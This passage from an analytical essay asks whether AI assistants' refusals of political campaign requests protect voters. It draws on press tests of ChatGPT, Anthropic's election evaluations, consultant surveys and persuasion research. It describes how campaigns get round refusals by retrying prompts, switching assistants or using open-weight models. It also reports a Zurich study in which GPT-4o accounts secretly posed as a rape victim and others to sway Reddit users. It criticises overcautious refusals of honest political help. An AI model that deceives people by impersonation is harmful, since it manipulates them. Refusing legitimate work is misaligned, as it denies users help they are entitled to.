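In March 2023, OpenAI banned most political campaigning with its models, including campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups. Later that year, the Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging "suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump" and for a case to persuade a city dweller in their 20s to vote for Biden. ChatGPT wrote both, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. The message to the women promised economic growth, jobs and a safe environment for their families.

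OpenAI had said it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of campaign text, but this would not have caught a request for a single message. Kim Malfacini, who worked on product policy there, said the company also wanted to avoid blocking harmless material, such as disease-prevention campaigns. The following January, Mozilla (2024), the foundation behind the Firefox browser, found no improvement. On the day OpenAI published its approach to that year's elections, a researcher used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to make campaign advertisements for several types of voter in about five minutes.

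*SpecEval*, the 2025 audit in which GPT-4.1 scored below its own average on avoiding political manipulation, was more systematic. For each rule in a company's published guidelines, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write test prompts and kept 20. AI judges then decided whether each model's answers followed the rule. With only 20 prompts, one different verdict changes a score by five percentage points. The judges were also sometimes too literal. They marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's rule was to give generic advice and a disclaimer. They may therefore have penalised some reasonable answers about politics too, especially as OpenAI's rule on political manipulation was unclear about honest messages.

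Anthropic reported much better results from its April 2026 test of 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, making about one mistake in 600 requests. Since campaign content counted as legitimate, a model could not get a high score by refusing everything political. But Anthropic does not say whether any of the prompts named a group, so we can't tell from the test how Claude would respond to a request for forty segmented text messages.

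The models did slightly worse when simulated users worked towards an influence operation over several messages. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Anthropic also tested whether its models could run such an operation on their own. With their usual training and safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without that training and those safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half, which shows that training can make a model refuse work it is able to do.

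The newest test of group-targeted requests is again from the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). In late July and early August 2026, reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, on behalf of a female veteran running for office. ChatGPT wrote several. Given the same prompt around the start of September, it declined to target a demographic group and offered general fundraising language instead. It also wrote an email asking voters to donate to a named candidate, then refused the identical request later the same day.

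The handful of prompts shows that in 2026, three years after the Post's first test, a campaign could still get a targeted message from ChatGPT on some days. The sample is too small to measure how often ChatGPT refuses.

### Where campaigns go instead

If one assistant refuses a campaign's request, the campaign can try another. In March 2026, the American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members for *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026). ChatGPT was the most popular tool, used by 74%, but 51% used Google's Gemini and 42% used Claude. Since these shares add up to well over 100%, many consultants must have used more than one assistant.

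Organisations can also switch products completely. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Gemini. An official said staff had used AI more that year under this policy. This was an employer's rule rather than a refusal by an assistant, but it shows that an organisation can easily do without two of the leading products.

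Republican consultants were more likely than Democratic consultants to use xAI's Grok (25% to 5%) and AI built specifically for campaigns (14% to 3%). Grok 4 had fulfilled every controversial request in the 2025 free-speech test, so Republicans were more likely to have a permissive assistant available if the others refused. Even if ChatGPT and Claude refused both parties equally, the refusals could inconvenience Democrats more.

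A campaign that an assistant turns down can also hire a consultant to write its forty texts, as campaigns did before AI. But the consultant may use the same assistant, since 57% of the consultants in the survey used AI every day, up from 34% a year earlier.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control because the developer can't see requests or suspend accounts. A model doesn't have to be the best available to write a text message. In most of the comparisons described earlier, general messages from GPT-4, a 2023 model, did at least as well as the consultants', and open-weight models have long since caught up with it. Running one takes some technical skill, though, and a campaign is more likely to hire a software company to do it than to have volunteers who can.

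A campaign could still reach voters through an assistant that refuses to write its messages. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes campaigns that shape their published material so that chatbots will repeat it when voters ask about candidates.

It is hard to tell how much of their writing campaigns now do with AI. The Post found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, and two of them said in their filings that they had used it for advertising. The Republican National Committee, OpenAI's largest political customer, spent only about $9,700. Consultants told the Post that the filings understate how many candidates use AI to write to voters. The AAPC survey found that consultants mostly valued AI for internal work, and a survey by Anchor Change, a technology policy consultancy, found the same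 among campaign professionals. Yet Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who advises campaigns on AI, told the Post that most people use it to write emails, advertisements and scripts but don't admit it. He may be right, since consultants have reason to stress uses that break no rules and don't put voters off.

### Chatbots that text voters

During the midterms, specialist companies also sold chatbots that discuss politics with voters by text message, a use of AI that OpenAI explicitly prohibits. In July 2026, Tom Carroll of Convos, one of these companies, told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 so far in 2026. According to Wilson, a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies. The chatbot can then answer questions within seconds, in many languages,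 and record what each voter cares about.

Most people don't reply. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another of these companies, said that about 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those who do exchange ten or more texts. The company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts.

Even opponents of AI felt some pressure to use it. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, said in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI". He still used chatbots to text voters because he thought they would help people feel listened to. He called the decision probably the most complicated of his campaign.

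Others in the texting business refused to follow. Josh Justice, who runs a campaign texting company, told NPR that he thought it was unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, though a disclaimer would make it a lot better. Nathan Rifkin, whose firm works for progressives, worried that voters could get a bot to say something horrific in a candidate's voice. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Such laws still apply if a campaign switches to another model.

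### Strong in experiments, hard to find in elections

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that elections do not yet show the effects we would expect if AI can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this and lost badly. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, but if Republican advertising had caused a late swing, they should have underestimated Republicans. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted with chatbots replied.

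Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five cases scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

This is mostly because people in experiments have agreed to read what the AI writes, while a voter can delete a text without opening it. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

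In the British experiments with debaters and canvassers, a conversation with AI moved opinion by 12.9 points at first and by 1.9 points after several months. If 1.7% of targeted voters reply and the AI moves them just as far, average opinion among everyone targeted moves by about 0.22 points at first and 0.03 points later. If tailoring adds 0.43 points to each conversation, as in the larger British study, it adds less than 0.01 points to that average. These are changes in attitude, so the effect on votes could be smaller still. This rough calculation doesn't apply to ordinary texts, which people can read without replying.

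The election results are weaker evidence. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. An October poll already includes anyone an advertisement persuaded in September, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a half-point effect in the other direction. An AI-generated advertisement may also make the same argument as one shot by a film crew, so spending on AI-generated advertisements doesn't measure how many voters heard an AI argue. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, note that many of these advertisements didn't disclose the use of AI. The midterms are evidence against an enormous effect, but they can't rule out one large enough to decide a close race.

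There is also some evidence that AI persuasion would be worth buying. In a study that Tadepalli himself cites, conversations with AI before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland had several times the effect of typical political advertisements. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks that getting people's attention is difficult and changing their existing views is harder still. But he cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people and puts the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional methods. On those figures, a million dollars would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. This is a useful advantage for a campaign, though not a revolutionary one, and it is an estimate rather than a result from an actual election.

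Experiments may also understate how persuasive AI can be, because ethical researchers don't let it lie freely. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two tests of GPT-4o, both based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's test, paid raters placed the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly let it post on the forum, its accounts reached the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

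The two tests measured different things, and the percentiles don't show how much the lies contributed. People on that forum have also asked for opposing arguments, so getting their attention wasn't a problem. Still, the AI persuaded people outside an ordinary experiment, and it used invented people much like the dairy farmer. Linch gives more weight to the weak effects elsewhere, but guesses that AI is overall somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional in persuasiveness.

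Getting people's attention may become less of an obstacle as more of them ask assistants about politics, because they start the conversation themselves. Huxiu's commentary warns that if AI becomes the main way people get political information, even a small effect per conversation could give the AI's owners great power. Refusing to write leaflets would not reduce that risk.

### What a refusal can still achieve

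Refusals slow a campaign down, and how much depends heavily on how consistently the assistant refuses. Suppose an assistant refuses 80% of requests for a targeted text, and each attempt is independent. A campaign worker would need five attempts on average to get one text and 200 to get all forty, which is about an afternoon's work. If the assistant refuses 98% of the time, the worker would need an average of 50 attempts per text and 2,000 for all forty, and would probably use something else. An increase in the refusal rate therefore matters most when the rate is already close to 100%, and ChatGPT's behaviour in 2026 suggests it was some way from that.

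A company can avoid some of this effort by acting against software vendors. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reported that OpenAI did this early on. A vendor with 50 clients makes many requests from one account and advertises what it does, so it is easier to find than 50 campaign workers. Cutting it off affects all its clients at once, at least until it moves to another model.

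A refusal may also improve what a campaign sends, even if it doesn't stop the campaign. When ChatGPT declined to write a message aimed at mothers, it offered a general fundraising text instead. A campaign that accepts usually loses little persuasive power, and its critics can answer the general text more easily. A busy volunteer may accept the general text, but a determined consultant probably won't.

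Finally, a company may refuse because it doesn't want to take part, whatever others do. A printer can refuse to forge a ballot paper even if another printer would do it. This is a good reason to refuse the dairy farmer's post, because writing it means helping to deceive people, but a poor reason to refuse the op-ed for conservatives, because helping with that isn't wrong. Malfacini told the Post in 2023 that OpenAI didn't want to "wade into those waters". A company is entitled to that preference, but acting on it protects the company more than voters.

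### What refusals cost honest users

Large organisations can get around refusals most easily. In the AAPC survey, 61% of consultants at firms with more than 25 employees said their firm paid for enterprise or custom AI tools, compared with 14% at firms with five or fewer. The survey didn't cover volunteers or tenants' associations, but they presumably have even less access to such tools.

Erratic enforcement is unfair in another way. A volunteer who accepts a refusal goes without help, while someone who asks again later may get it. People who read and obey the rules lose the most. Parties also pressure each other to ignore the rules. Katie Harbath, who runs Anchor Change, told the Post that some on the left were asking why they shouldn't use AI if the right was using it.

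Campaigns can respond to a ban by hiding their use of AI. They already have a reason to hide it, because voters tend to trust a message less if they know AI generated it. Consultants told the Post that they expected campaigns to leave more AI-generated advertising to super PACs, outside groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Voters would then find it harder to hold a candidate responsible for a nasty advertisement.

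Some refusals also make little sense to users. Wilson complained that a campaign can use ChatGPT to develop a policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting it. OpenAI can defend the distinction on the grounds that a post, unlike a policy memo, reaches the public. But refusing to help a candidate write an honest post about the policy doesn't seem to benefit voters.

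The downside of refusing is clearest with the 67-year-old Baptist Republican. He isn't running a campaign, so unless he is an impostor, refusing him doesn't change what any campaign sends. He either goes without the best case against his own view or hears it from an assistant whose maker is less careful about the facts.
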